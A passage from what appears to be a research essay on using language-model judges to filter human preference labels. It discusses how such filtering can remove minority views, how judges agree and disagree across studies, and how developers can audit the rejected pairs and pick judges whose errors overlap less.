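The loop improved little where its pairs contained no relevant signal. For example, accuracy on safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, because the model never wrote deliberately harmful responses. Goel and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model gained more when its mistakes differed from the weaker model's.

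### Minority views among the rejected labels

Even a selector whose errors are independent can remove valid labels. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains a short correct answer and a long correct one, and people prefer the short one 30% of the time. If a judge picks the long answer 90% of the time, whatever the person chose, then keeping only the labels it agrees with leaves 630 of the 700 labels for long answers and 30 of the 300 for short ones. The share of labels that favour the short answer falls from 30% to under 5%, but the labels' accuracy, measured against the majority's preference, rises from 70% to 95%.

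*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that disputes of this kind are common. In the study, 21 language models compared about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each attribute, and each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data. In one pair about home workouts, 19 judges all found the same response more specific, but split 8 to 11 on which was better.

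Some disputes are about facts rather than priorities. When judges disagreed overall, they agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy and 66% on whether the final answer was correct. A filter that drops every disputed label therefore treats factual mistakes and differences in taste alike. Cao and colleagues offer a possible remedy. They kept each model's attribute judgments and learned new weights for the attributes from a dataset's own labels, which raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer could fit the weights to the annotators, or to each group of annotators, before filtering, though the study did not test this.

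Asking a model to judge as different kinds of people is less promising. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 13B descriptions of the annotators behind two datasets of hate speech and abuse. On tweets about Brexit, the personas agreed with one another more than the real annotators did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.55 compared with 0.35. On abusive conversations, only two of the eight personas resembled any of the real annotators. A current model with better prompts might do better, since Llama 2 13B is old and weak, and one of the prompts asked about hate "towards Brexit" rather than whether a tweet was hateful.

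The strongest reason to doubt that filtering loses minority views is that much disagreement is just inconsistency, and a filter loses little by dropping labels that the same annotators would not repeat. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic-HH twice, once by rating each response and once by choosing between them. The same person's two judgments agreed only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice.

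But the study gives little support to the idea that a filter simply removes ambiguous pairs. Few pairs were ambiguous in both formats, and small language models disagreed on almost entirely different pairs than people did. Which pairs count as ambiguous therefore depends heavily on who judges them and how the question is asked. Dropping the pairs with the largest human disagreements raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, but an increase was almost guaranteed because the filter selects for agreement.

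None of these three studies ran a filter and counted the views it removed, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large its effect is. Two earlier results also support it: riddle judges were biased against unexpected answers, and several models failed to match Latinx annotators on safety.

A selector keeps only labels that a person chose, whereas an annotator imposes its bias on every item. This difference is the usual defence of selection, but it doesn't protect the minority's share of the labels. If the judge in the example wrote all 1,000 labels, the short answer would win 10% of the time, twice its share after filtering. But those labels wouldn't preserve the minority's view either, because they would be unrelated to which people preferred short answers, or where.

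### Auditing the rejected data

Whether a selector's bias is easier to detect than an annotator's depends on whether the developer stores the rejected pairs. People can audit an annotator by relabelling a sample of the finished dataset. The same audit would miss most of what a selector did, because the pairs it rejected are no longer in the dataset. If the developer has stored them, the selector takes less work to audit. Each rejected pair already has a human label, often with a record of who gave it, so the developer can compare rejection rates between groups, dialects or topics without collecting new labels. With 200 labels from each of two groups, a developer would usually detect the difference between rejection rates of 10% and 20%.

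A higher rate might only mean that one group made more mistakes. People from that group could test this by checking a random sample blind.

Scarinci and colleagues had seven models, each with three different prompts, check whether product descriptions supported 12,726 labels. Experts then audited all 1,416 labels that the majority disputed. The paper's counts imply that 946 of these were wrong and 470 were right, so a filter that dropped them all would have removed about one correct label for every two wrong ones. The paper also reports 98% precision in detecting wrong labels, which does not fit those counts. Replacing the disputed labels with the majority's choice would have corrected 786 labels and made 470 correct ones wrong.

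An expert also checked 400 of the labels that the majority had accepted and overturned 12, all of which had split the judges. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels in the sample, but the true error rate for unanimous labels could still be as high as about 3%. Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts, so a developer can't assume that an error rate from one task holds for another and needs to check a sample of the accepted labels as well.

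Using judges from different families helps modestly. In the Amazon study, errors correlated at 0.53 between different prompts to the same model and at 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, and one model with three prompts was 89.9% accurate. In Kohli's main test, two models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors (0.44) than two from different companies (0.39), and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies.

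Adding a second model therefore helps more than adding a second prompt, but a model's developer is a poor guide to which one to add. It is better to measure how much each candidate's mistakes overlap with those in the original labels, using a sample with trusted answers. The sample need not be large, since Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items.
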